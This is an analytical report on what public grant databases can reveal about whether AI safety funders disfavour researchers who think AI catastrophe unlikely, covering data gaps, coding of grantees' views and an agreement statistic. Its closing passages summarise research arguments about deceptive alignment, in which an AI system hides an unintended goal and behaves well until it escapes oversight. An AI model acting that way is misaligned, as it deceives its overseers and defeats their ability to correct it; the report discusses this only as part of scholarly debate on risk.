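# What public grant databases can and cannot show about AI safety funders' bias against AI optimists

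## The accusation, the funders and the people called optimists

AI safety philanthropy is private giving that aims to lower the chance of a global catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research, public policy work and the training of new researchers. A few foundations and funds, called *safety funders* in this report, give much of the money, and several publish lists of their grants. Critics say that these funders shut out researchers who think such a catastrophe is unlikely. Defenders deny it, and people on both sides cite the lists.

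The researchers in question are *AI optimists*, people who have publicly argued that advanced AI is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. They may still expect AI to do a good deal of harm, for example to jobs or politics.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, traces it to a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it funds. The bulletin, whose figures are often guesses from public information, counts about $400 million of public AI safety grants for 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient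 Giving's AI governance grants, has said that its staff are very unsure how large the risk is, and that most of its AI money has therefore gone to developing talent and to basic research.

Coefficient Giving recommends grants, and donors then make them. Good Ventures is the main donor, but Muehlhauser's team and its sister teams also advise more than twenty others, each with its own preferences. A proposal can therefore fail at either stage, and an outsider will rarely know which. Muehlhauser has acknowledged that Good Ventures did not think itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. That preference concerns politics, not AI risk, but a conservative optimist turned down because of it could easily mistake it for hostility to optimism. Coefficient Giving also finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so it can pass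 over an optimist without rejecting a proposal.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, started in 2019, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Its stated aim is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, as well as constructive projects such as AI for healthcare. According to the bulletin, the fund gave $35 million across 89 grants in 2025. An optimist who thinks speed limits are a mistake could reasonably decide not to apply after reading those priorities.

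Two smaller funders matter because they deal with individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The bulletin's figure for it is about $3 million, which is rough because the fund has not posted a payout report in a long time. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is an open platform where every grant is public. "Regrantors", people who decide independently where money goes, do much of the choosing. Manifund distributed about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025. If there is bias at Manifund, one regrantor may have it and another may not.

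### Belrose and Pope

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are probably the best-known optimists among people who do technical work on AI. In late 2023 they launched a website called "AI Optimists" with an essay, "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes (2023), a much more pessimistic researcher, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. By his summary, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". He was glad to have opponents who made substantive arguments.

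One of their arguments concerns how engineers train neural networks. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts all of them at once. Pope and Belrose call this white-box optimisation. Parents and employers can reward and punish what a person does, but they cannot directly adjust whatever in the brain produced the behaviour. Pope adds that engineers have this advantage even when they have no idea how the network works inside, because the procedure makes the adjustments for them. If so, training should tend to gradually remove a hidden hostile motive along with everything else that does not help the network do its task. Byrnes objected that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so the argument cannot cover every system that learns. Belrose answered that the argument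 does not require future AI to resemble today's language models, only that engineers keep using white-box optimisation and do not fall back on rewards and punishments.

Pope made the other argument in an April 2023 essay. Some pessimists expect a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to new domains while its values fail to keep up. They often cite human evolution as the precedent, because humans went from naked apes to spacefarers in a geologically short time. Pope replies that human evolution was "a series of events that happened for specific, mechanistic reasons", and that we can learn nothing about AI from it unless the same mechanisms operate in AI research. Open Philanthropy itself later gave the essay a prize. *The conscience of AI*, a February 2024 profile from Oregon State University, reports that Pope puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%, but worries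 that a few people could use AI to censor more effectively or to halt social progress.

People often confuse two other groups with the optimists. A *capability sceptic* doubts that very powerful AI is near, but could consistently believe that such a system would kill everyone if built. Pope is not a capability sceptic. He moved into the field around 2019 because he thought AI would become a substantial force in the world fairly soon. An *accelerationist* wants AI development to go faster. The usual example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who published an essay that June on how AI would save the world. He is also an optimist, since he dismissed the idea of software that decides to murder the human race. But a funder who turned him down might be objecting to the speed he wants and not to his estimate of the risk. Pope's worries about censorship and concentrated power don't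 imply that AI development should go faster, so they don't make him an accelerationist.

Belrose is now Head of Interpretability at EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, according to EleutherAI's *Staff* page. Any grant for her work may therefore appear in a public list under EleutherAI's name. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and safety researchers who fear catastrophe also do a great deal of it. The index ML Anthology lists interpretability papers by Belrose from as recently as 2026, including one from 2024 that Pope co-wrote. Pope's current position is harder to establish. His Oregon State profile lists him as a doctoral student in computer science, but more than two years later he may well have left.

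### Who has accused the funders, and of what

The most prominent accusation against the funders concerns what they pay for. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest, and concludes that the movement is "a top down one". An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that AI has enormous potential and poses unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports nonpartisan work on both. In Roytburg's account, neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt names an optimist who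 asked for money and did not get it.

*Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, an essay by a critic of the safety community, comes closer to alleging exclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) It claims that when the community asks for money, it is really asking for projects that assume its own beliefs, led by its members or by "people who are on board with their beliefs about AGI". This is one critic's interpretation of the community's requests and does not describe any grant decision.

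Fear of losing funding is better documented than actual loss of funding. In December 2021 Luke Kemp and a co-author published a paper criticising the methods of research on existential risk. The accompanying post, *Democratising Risk*, says that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including a dispute about whether funders in the effective altruism movement would drop them and their institutions. They added that they did not know whether the fear was warranted. They were also not optimists in the relevant sense, since a person can think a field's methods are poor and still consider its subject deadly serious.

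So the public accusation is mostly general. It describes a climate, and it seldom comes with a named optimist, a proposal and a refusal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, makes the opposite accusation. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which he published to invite rebuttals, he holds that Open Philanthropy and its circle expected AGI too late and rated the chance of ruin too low, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". His complaint and Sacks's may be compatible, since a funder that favored moderate estimates would disappoint both someone who put the chance of ruin at 1% and someone who put it at 95%.

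Muehlhauser's reply to critics of Open Philanthropy is the most direct denial on record. He posted it on an effective altruism forum, almost certainly between the November 2024 US election and the January 2025 inauguration, because he refers in the same thread to the "incoming" Republican control of government. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way" about basic premises of its work on global catastrophic risks, including whether AI poses risks on that scale. He also warned that a refusal to fund something does not show why it was refused, and that most of the guesses he had seen about the reasons were wrong.

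His figure of "hundreds" is weaker evidence than it first seems. The programme he described covers biological threats as well as AI, and a person can reject one of its premises without being an AI optimist. He linked one example and gave no breakdown, so the hundreds could include many optimists or very few. He was also describing his own employer. But if one takes him at his word, his statement does rule out the crudest version of the charge, that agreement is a condition of getting any money at all.

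Yudkowsky has set a stricter test that optimists could also use. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he says that tolerance of dissenters, talks by them and party invitations will not impress him, and that he wants to see that people with the dissenting view had the power to direct money.

### Three claims inside one accusation

"Safety funders are biased against optimists" can mean at least three things:

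- *Decision bias*: an optimist's proposal has a lower chance of funding than an equally good proposal from someone else.
- *Deterrence*: optimists do not apply, or do not speak openly, because they expect a refusal.
- A *scope limit*: the funder pays only for projects that aim to reduce catastrophic risk, whoever proposes them.

Suppose a researcher who has written a well-known essay arguing against AI doom asks a safety funder for $150,000. She wants to plant a hidden goal in a small language model, continue training it on ordinary tasks, and measure whether this gradually removes the goal, as she expects. The funder sends a short refusal.

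Perhaps the grantmaker recognised her name, assumed she would read any result as good news, and marked her down. That is decision bias if a colleague with the same plan and record, but a reputation for being more pessimistic about AI, would have got the money. Or perhaps she wrote that her purpose was to show that rules on AI are needless, and the fund pays only for work that makes catastrophe less likely. That is a scope limit, because the fund would have refused the same proposal from the pessimistic colleague. Or perhaps she expected hostility, cut the hypothesis and the explanation of why it matters, and sent in a proposal so vague that any fair reader would have turned it down. That is deterrence, even though she did apply. Or the refusal may have nothing to do with her views, since Open Philanthropy, like most funders, declines the great majority of the proposals it receives.

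The letter could be word for word the same in every case. Identifying decision bias would require the proposals, including the refused ones, and some way of judging whether they were equally good. Identifying deterrence would require testimony from people who stayed away or trimmed what they wrote. Identifying a scope limit would require the funder's rules and some evidence that it applies them to everybody.

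The words "equally good" in the definition of decision bias are hard to apply, because a grantmaker's view of AI risk can affect her judgement of a project's quality. If she thinks the white-box argument is mistaken, she will honestly judge a project that rests on it to be weaker. She would see this as quality control, while an optimist would see it as the very bias in question. Muehlhauser has said that his own inside view is that superintelligence, if anyone builds it under conditions close to today's, would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is more agnostic once he gives weight to other people's opinions. Someone with that view may well assess an optimist's project fairly, but his judgement of its quality is not independent of his view of the risk.

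People dispute whether a scope limit is a bias. The argument against calling it one is that donors may choose their cause, and a malaria fund that turns down a heart study is not prejudiced against cardiologists. The limit applies to projects rather than people, so an optimist can still win money for work such as interpretability, which is useful on nearly any view of the risk. Open Philanthropy's rule was also fairly loose in practice. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 research areas and gave priority to proposals within them, but Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside them too.

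The reply is that nobody doubts that malaria exists, whereas the size of the risk from AI is in dispute. A rule that funds only work to reduce the risk assumes one answer to that dispute. It falls hardest on optimists, because the project they most want to do is often one that would show the risk to be small. The same document openly describes its research directions as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so the choice of evaluators shapes the scope before anyone applies. The reply is strongest against a funder that professes uncertainty. If Open Philanthropy's staff really did not know how large the risk was, a good study suggesting that it is small was worth money to them, and they could not easily have called it out of scope.

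The accusation can be about individuals or about the whole field. The claim that funders treat individual optimists unfairly requires bias in funding decisions, and a scope limit that funders apply evenly is a good defence against it. But safety money could have tilted the whole field towards research that presupposes danger even if every decision was fair.

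## Assembling the grant records and finding their gaps

Testing a claim of bias, whether in individual refusals or across the whole field, starts with a table of grants. Ideally, each row would give the funder, the recipient, the people doing the work, the amount, the date, the purpose, who recommended the grant, and whether the recipient answered an open call or the funder approached them. No public source has all of this, and every one is *award-only data*, meaning that it covers the grants a funder made but not the applications it refused.

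### Coefficient Giving's databases

Coefficient Giving has a separate grant database for each of its funds and no single list. The two funds that matter most for AI safety are Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities. For 2025, the November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million under Navigating Transformative AI and 43 worth $85.0 million under GCR Opportunities.

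According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases include "the vast majority" of the grants each fund has ever made. In rare cases it withholds a grant because publicity could endanger the recipient's safety or privacy or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. Entries usually appear within a few months, though staff sometimes wait for the recipient to announce the grant first. Some entries combine several similar grants. Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) tells applicants only that "many grants" appear in the databases.

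The withheld grants are unlikely to be a random sample. If funders often withhold grants because they are politically sensitive, the missing grants are mostly for policy work, and a count of policy grants will be too low by an unknown amount. Grants to AI optimists could also be missing if the recipients did not want colleagues to know they had taken a safety funder's money.

The end of the written summaries is a bigger loss. From 2012 to mid-2025, Open Philanthropy published a page for most grants with a short account of the work, and those pages are still online. *Cambridge in America*, a page on the grant-record site Longterm Wiki, reproduces a typical one. The grant gave $517,693 over two years to Cambridge in America, the University of Cambridge's US fundraising arm, for a test of how well AI agents do data science. From the summary, an analyst can learn that three academics, Lorenzo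 Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke, were in charge and that the money came through a call for proposals. Without it, the analyst would have only a fundraising charity, a title, an amount and a date.

Open Philanthropy's old site also had a list view, which showed roughly what a grant record contains without a summary page. One 2025 entry gives the title "General Support", the recipient (the London Initiative for Safe AI), a focus area, the amount ($1,647,005) and a date. In mid-2025, an analyst who wanted more could look for a summary page, but a grant made a year later will usually not have one.

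In 2021 Open Philanthropy recorded four grants to Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, as a single entry totaling $9,420,000. Longterm Wiki's copy of the entry gives the purpose and names Nick Beckstead as the grant investigator, the staff member who examined the proposal. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The post names two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott. According to the bulletin, the database still had no entry for this larger grant on 1 November, so its public record was a sentence or two in a blog post.

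The researchers' names matter most for a test of bias, because without them the analyst cannot look up anyone's views. The mention of a call for proposals is also useful, since it shows that the researchers applied and the funder did not simply pick them. If every entry named the grantmaker who investigated it, one could check whether some grantmakers fund optimists and others never do.

Summaries also help distinguish separate grants from duplicate records. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, received several general support grants from Open Philanthropy in quick succession. (A general support grant funds an organisation as a whole, not a named project or person.) According to its summary, one of these, for $600,000 over three years, is separate from a grant made in November 2024. Someone working from titles alone might have deleted it as a duplicate.

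Combined entries cause the opposite error. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* reproduces a single record that covers scholarships for multiple people, written before Open Philanthropy had a final list of recipients or a total. Counting this record as one grant to one recipient leaves out the individual decisions needed to test for decision bias.

### The missing $160 million

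Resolution is a nonprofit that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (10 July 2026) reports that Resolution announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving that week. It is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date. The *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that the grant was missing from the public database, and it was still missing in the edition of 1 November, almost four months after the announcement.

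The bulletin also lists as missing the Redwood grant and $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The amounts are large beside everything that the two databases did contain for 2026:

| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI, in the database | 75 | $240.6 million |
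| GCR Opportunities, in the database | 13 | $46.3 million |
| Resolution, missing | 1 | $160 million |
| Redwood Research, missing | 1 | more than $70 million |
| Tsimerman's institute, missing | 1 | $10 million |

The three missing awards total at least $240 million, about as much as all the 2026 grants listed under Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving also says it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. That is more than the $286.9 million that both databases together showed for 2026 when Manifund checked in the autumn.

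Resolution announced the grant in July, so Coefficient Giving cannot have been waiting for that announcement. Ordinary delay seems the most likely explanation. The grant is also awkward to record. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. An analyst has to decide whether to record $108 million or $160 million, and may have to change the figure a year later.

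If optimists had received $10 million of the money in the 2026 databases, their share would be 3.5%. Adding Resolution's $160 million would cut it to 2.2%, even though no decision about any optimist had changed. Their share of the number of grants would barely change, because the total would rise only from 88 to 89. The number of grants is usually a safer measure of how a funder treats people than the dollar amount.

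Totals for earlier years are more settled, but they still change. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for GCR Opportunities fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, which the bulletin attributes to re-dated or reclassified grants. Coefficient Giving's own totals also don't match its databases. It reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while Navigating Transformative AI lists $324.3 million for that year, so some of the money must be in another database or in none. Anyone who downloads these records should keep a copy and give its date with every figure.

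### The smaller funders' lists

EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and replaced it with a new Transformative AI Fund. Fund managers used to write payout reports explaining why they had made each grant. EA Funds later moved to a public database that lists each grant's fund, project summary, recipient and amount. EA Funds still thought the reports were excellent, but writing them took time that managers could have spent evaluating applications, and they came out later than it wanted.

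The reports contain information that the database lacks. One by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues covers January 2022 to April 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. It shows that the fund accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding those that managers turned down without a full review. It also shows that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. The last such report ends in March 2024.

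The database is also incomplete. It lists 700 Long-Term Future Fund grants worth $30.6 million, whereas EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Some of the roughly 123 missing grants may have been left out because the recipients wanted privacy. The two sources agree exactly for 2025, so the gap is in other years. The 2026 entries were also late. In October, EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter, which raised the year's recorded total from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. None of the Transformative AI Fund's grants had appeared by 1 November.

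This matters out of proportion to the sums involved, because an optimist working alone was more likely to appear among the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees than in Coefficient Giving's lists. Grantees may also ask for privacy because they worry about what colleagues would think, and that worry could easily be correlated with their views on AI risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations round by round, but recommendations are not payments, and the lists change after publication. The fund announced the results of its 2026 main round on 30 September, five months after applications closed. By mid-October the total had fallen from $64.58 million to $63.13 million, for 115 grants. On 3 October the fund withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because it found some of his public statements objectionable. He had already received an earlier, smaller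 grant, but his name is no longer on the list, so someone who copied it in November would not know that the fund had ever approved him.

Even a copy from the first day would have listed only awards, leaving out every application that was turned down. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, has acknowledged that it did not go ahead with some applications its evaluators had recommended. Those cases would be very informative for a test of decision bias, because an evaluator said yes and somebody else said no.

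Jaan Tallinn is also no longer the only donor. Dustin Moskovitz contributed $29.03 million to the 2026 round, compared with Tallinn's $34.10 million. Anyone who treats Coefficient Giving's database as a complete record of Moskovitz's AI giving could miss that money.

### Who paid and who decided

US tax filings are useful because the law requires them even from funders that don't publicise their grants. Tax-exempt organisations file a public annual return, Form 990. A charity that makes grants lists each US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000, with the amount and a few words about the purpose. For grants to individuals in the United States, it gives only the type of grant, the number of recipients and the total, so the return doesn't name independent researchers. Private foundations file a different form, the 990-PF, which names each recipient. A charity whose financial year ends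 in December can take until the following November to file, and the return may become public even later.

The funder named on a tax return is not always the one that chose the grant. As of February 2026, Good Ventures reported that all its grantmaking ran through Coefficient Giving, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's guide to advocacy groups. A Good Ventures return would therefore list grants that Coefficient Giving's staff had investigated. An analyst who treated the two as independent funders would count one investigation as two judgements in the grantee's favour.

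Grants from donor-advised funds are harder to trace. A donor gives money to a charity that manages such accounts, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the charity on where to send the money. The charity's tax return lists the charity as the payer and names the recipients, but it does not show which donor suggested which grant. Coefficient Giving's privacy policy says it administers donor-advised funds, so some of the money it influences may pass through them. The policy also mentions affiliated *fiscal sponsors*, which are established charities that accept money for projects that are not legal entities. The grant record may then name the sponsor, and the analyst has to find out which project the money was for.

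### Trace, and money that appears twice

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database that combines most of these sources and that anyone can download. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post, reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, more than 4,500 grants and more than 700 funders. By 1 November the database had reached $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Total funding had grown by a quarter and the number of grants by less than a tenth, so a few very large entries probably account for much of the increase.

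Trace saves a lot of work, but it has the same gaps as its sources and adds guesses. Manifund (2026) explains that AI does most of the tagging by cause and may get it wrong. For funders that do not report their donations, Trace includes Manifund's "best guesses" at the total. For example, Trace credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, with $47 million in 49 records, but only 9% of that money is in itemised grants. The rest is a lump estimate with no recipients listed, so it cannot show who got funded. Trace also includes many animal welfare grants, because they came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. A test for bias should exclude the lump estimates and check the cause tags by hand, at least for any grant that could affect the result.

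Combining lists can also count the same money twice. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, received a $25.6 million general support grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has since made its own grants, totaling $9.15 million by 1 November 2026. Adding the two figures gives $34.75 million, which may count some dollars twice. Outsiders cannot tell how many, because BlueDot has raised $71 million in total and its list does not match each grant to a donor. The same problem will arise with Resolution, whose $108 million includes a small budget for grants to others.

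A single grant list may combine money from many funders. Companies, charities and public bodies back the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The project has announced 60 awardees, but there are no published figures for how much each backer gave. An aggregator may also mistake the platform that carried the money for the funder. Longterm Wiki credited Manifund with a $35,000 award that came from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, which uses Manifund's site. An automated check later caught the mistake.

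Recipients need the same care as funders. Four of Manifund's regrantors together gave the research group Timaeus $143,000 in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, formerly called Sequent, so three names in the records now refer to one organisation. Several donors can also fund the same project, so grants can outnumber projects. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects.

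To measure total funding, one should count each dollar when it leaves its original donor and ignore later transfers. The last transfer matters for studying who gets funded, because that is where somebody chose a particular person or project. The bulletin's compiler thinks that double counting does not change the overall picture much, which is probably right for a total of several hundred million dollars. But optimists are a small group, so a single grant counted twice could be a large part of their recorded funding.

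### What the records show well

The records are good evidence of how concentrated the money is. The funders in the bulletin's main table gave about $566 million in 2025, about 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. Some of the figures are estimates, but even if all the other funders had given twice the amounts listed in the bulletin, Coefficient Giving would still account for more than half. A researcher it will not fund, for whatever reason, has lost the largest source of money in the field.

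Grant lists also show which topics get money, which bears on whether funders have tilted the field as a whole. In October 2024 one analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants by subject, mostly from their titles. The analyst found $28 million of grants for 2024 so far, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do. Other technical funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff accepted much of this and explained that many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. The lists had correctly shown a large shift in subject, but not the reason for it.

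The total was less reliable. The same staff member pointed out that $28 million was a modest underestimate, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website. Many grants for training and field-building were also in a separate category. Coefficient Giving now puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. Most of the difference probably comes from the wider definition, but anyone who quoted $28 million as Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year would have been off by a factor of six.

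## Classifying grantees by their views on AI risk

Grant records don't list recipients' views on AI risk, so an analyst who wants to know how many optimists a funder supports has to classify each recipient. Social scientists call this *coding*, which means assigning each case to a category based on evidence and written rules. Optimists are probably a small minority of grantees, so a few wrong labels can change the answer.

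### A coding procedure

A row in the table could stand for a grant, an organisation or a person. Colleagues in one organisation often disagree, so the safest choice is one row per person per award. Someone who won money in 2021 and again in 2025 then gets two rows, possibly with different codes. An analyst can later combine these rows into grants, but cannot recover individual views from a single code for a whole grant.

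The analyst should write down the categories before looking at any names. For views on catastrophe, four are enough:

- *Optimist*: has argued in public that a global catastrophe is unlikely.
- *Concerned*: has warned in public that such a catastrophe is a realistic danger.
- *Mixed*: meets both definitions.
- *Unknown*: has published nothing that settles the matter.

Capability scepticism and accelerationism need columns of their own, since neither settles what a person thinks about catastrophe.

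The word "unlikely" in these definitions is hard to apply. The SSC Podcast (2023), an audio edition of Scott Alexander's blog, listed the probabilities of an AI disaster that well-known people had given. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10–20%, while Yudkowsky seemed to think it was more than 90%. If anyone below 5% counts as an optimist, MacAskill is one, but he is also a founder of effective altruism, and critics would not accept a grant to him as proof that the movement's funders welcome dissent. Requiring a published argument and not just a number helps, and the "mixed" code covers people who think a disaster unlikely but still warn about it. Even so, the analyst should pick a cutoff in advance and then repeat the analysis with another, such as 10%, to see whether the conclusion changes.

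The best evidence of a grantee's views is an essay, talk or testimony in which they address the whole question of AI risk. A stated probability is useful only together with the question it answered, because the same person may give very different answers for "extinction this century" and "loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070." Surveys are less helpful because most publish only totals. In one on the podcast's list, by the researcher Katja Grace, the median machine learning researcher said 5–10%. That gives a rough idea of opinion in the field, but nobody can look up a particular grantee's answer.

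A person's employer or funder is not evidence of their views on AI risk. If a coder marks people as concerned because a safety funder has paid them, the data will show that safety funders pay concerned people, whether or not that is true.

Only evidence from before the award should count. People's views can change after a grant, sometimes because of it, so later statements may not reflect what they believed when the funder chose them. The funder may also have decided months before the date in the database, so an application deadline is a better cutoff where one is available.

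Two coders should then apply the same rules independently, ideally without knowing which funder paid whom or who was turned down. For each code, they should record the passage that justified it and the passage's date. They should compare results only after both have finished, and a third person should settle any disagreements. The published agreement rate should be calculated before the third person steps in, because that rate shows how clear the rules were.

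### Measuring agreement between coders

If few grantees are AI optimists, the percentage of grantees that two coders classify the same way can be a very misleading measure of how well the coders agree on who is an optimist.

| | Coder B: optimist | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: optimist | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coder A: not | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 92 of 100 people, but they would have agreed on most of them by chance. If each had labelled 10 people "optimist" at random, both would choose "optimist" for about 1% of people (10% of 10%) and "not" for about 81% (90% of 90%), so they would agree about 82% of the time.

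*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.56 is just below the 0.6 to 0.8 range that people often call "substantial", though the labels are only a convention. A more direct reason for worry is that the two coders agreed on only 6 of the 14 people in the table whom at least one of them called an optimist.

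If many grantees are coded "unknown", the analyst should calculate kappa for "optimist" against all other codes as well as for the full set, because two coders can agree closely on which grantees have written nothing about AI risk and still disagree about nearly all the others.

### Silence, fame and changes of mind

Most grantees have probably never published a view on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and some, such as engineers who build testing software, may have no reason to. Suppose that of 100 grantees, 8 are optimists, 22 are concerned and 70 are unknown. Optimists are then 8% of all grantees but 27% of those with a known view. Both figures are correct, but a critic might cite only the first and a defender only the second, so a report should give both, along with the number of unknowns.

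Grantees whose views can be classified are not typical of the rest. Most of them write essays, often on the few websites where members of the safety community debate each other. Alexander said he had trouble thinking of more "doomers" who were both famous enough for his audience and had given a specific number. Someone who privately thinks the risk is tiny but has never said so in public does not meet the definition of an AI optimist. A grantmaker who has met them may know their view, but an outsider has no way to find out.

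People also change their estimates. Alexander put his at about 33% but said he went back and forth "more than I can really justify". If a careful writer is that unsure of his number, an analyst should not read much into the difference between 4% and 6%.

A low estimate of AI risk can also depend on the success of the work that safety funders pay for. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* builds its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)", from a list of separate claims, each with its own probability. The claims include that AI developers have a safe process and that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more intelligent than people, is tractable. Someone who reasons this way might expect a much worse outcome if nobody worked on safety. Pope and Belrose are optimistic for a different reason, because they think ordinary training already gives engineers a great deal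 of control. A safety funder could easily agree with the 2.76% author about what to fund, so grouping that author with Pope and Belrose would make the funder look more open to dissent than it is. Coders should therefore note whether a low estimate assumes that safety work succeeds.

### The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

Defenders of Open Philanthropy can point to a case in which it seems to have rewarded optimists for their optimism. In March 2023 it launched the AI Worldviews Contest for essays that might change its views about AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winning entries, which shared $225,000. Pope's essay on evolution won one of the two first prizes.

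Counts of grantees in the grant database depend on the unit of analysis. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) is a single record for $225,000, dated August 2023. It covers six entries by eight people, because three economists wrote one essay together. An analyst could count it as one grant, six prizes or eight recipients.

Coding the six entries by title alone gives a different result from coding what each one argues and, separately, what its author believed. Four of the titles sound reassuring: Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Michael Cohen's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Those four entries won $137,500, or 61% of the money.

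| Entry by | Prize | Subject of the entry | Code for the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Whether markets expect advanced AI within 30 years | Unknown |
| Pope | $50,000 | One argument for catastrophe, which he rejects | Optimist, depending on the cutoff |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | One route to catastrophe, which he thinks very unlikely | Unknown |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Estimates of catastrophe and takeover from comparable cases | Unknown |
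| Cohen | $25,000 | One type of AI, which he thinks probably safe | Concerned |
| Bates | $25,000 | Uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk | Unknown |

"Unknown" in the last column means the entry alone does not establish the author's view. A coder would then search that person's other writing from before the award. The essay on markets is about when AI will arrive, so at most it is relevant to capability scepticism.

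Classifying even Pope takes some care. His essay is about the analogy with human evolution, and someone could accept all of it and still expect a catastrophe for other reasons. "AI is easy to control" would be enough to classify him, but he and Belrose published it a few months after the award, so it is not admissible. Earlier in 2023 he had replied at length to Yudkowsky, and readers of that reply reported his estimate of the chance of doom as 5%. That makes him an optimist under a cutoff of 10%, but not under one that requires less than 5%. The lower figures he gave later are also inadmissible.

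Wheaton's essay is about *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system picks up a goal its makers did not intend, realises that it is in training, and behaves well until it has escaped oversight. He says this requires the system to pursue goals, care about results beyond the current round of training, understand what its trainers want, and know that it is in training. His main argument is that modern systems should learn what people mean by following instructions and behaving ethically before they have any long-term goals, because they first learn from huge amounts of text. When a goal does form, training can point it at what the trainers want. Since many catastrophe scenarios rely on deceptive alignment, he concludes that people should lower their estimates of the risk.

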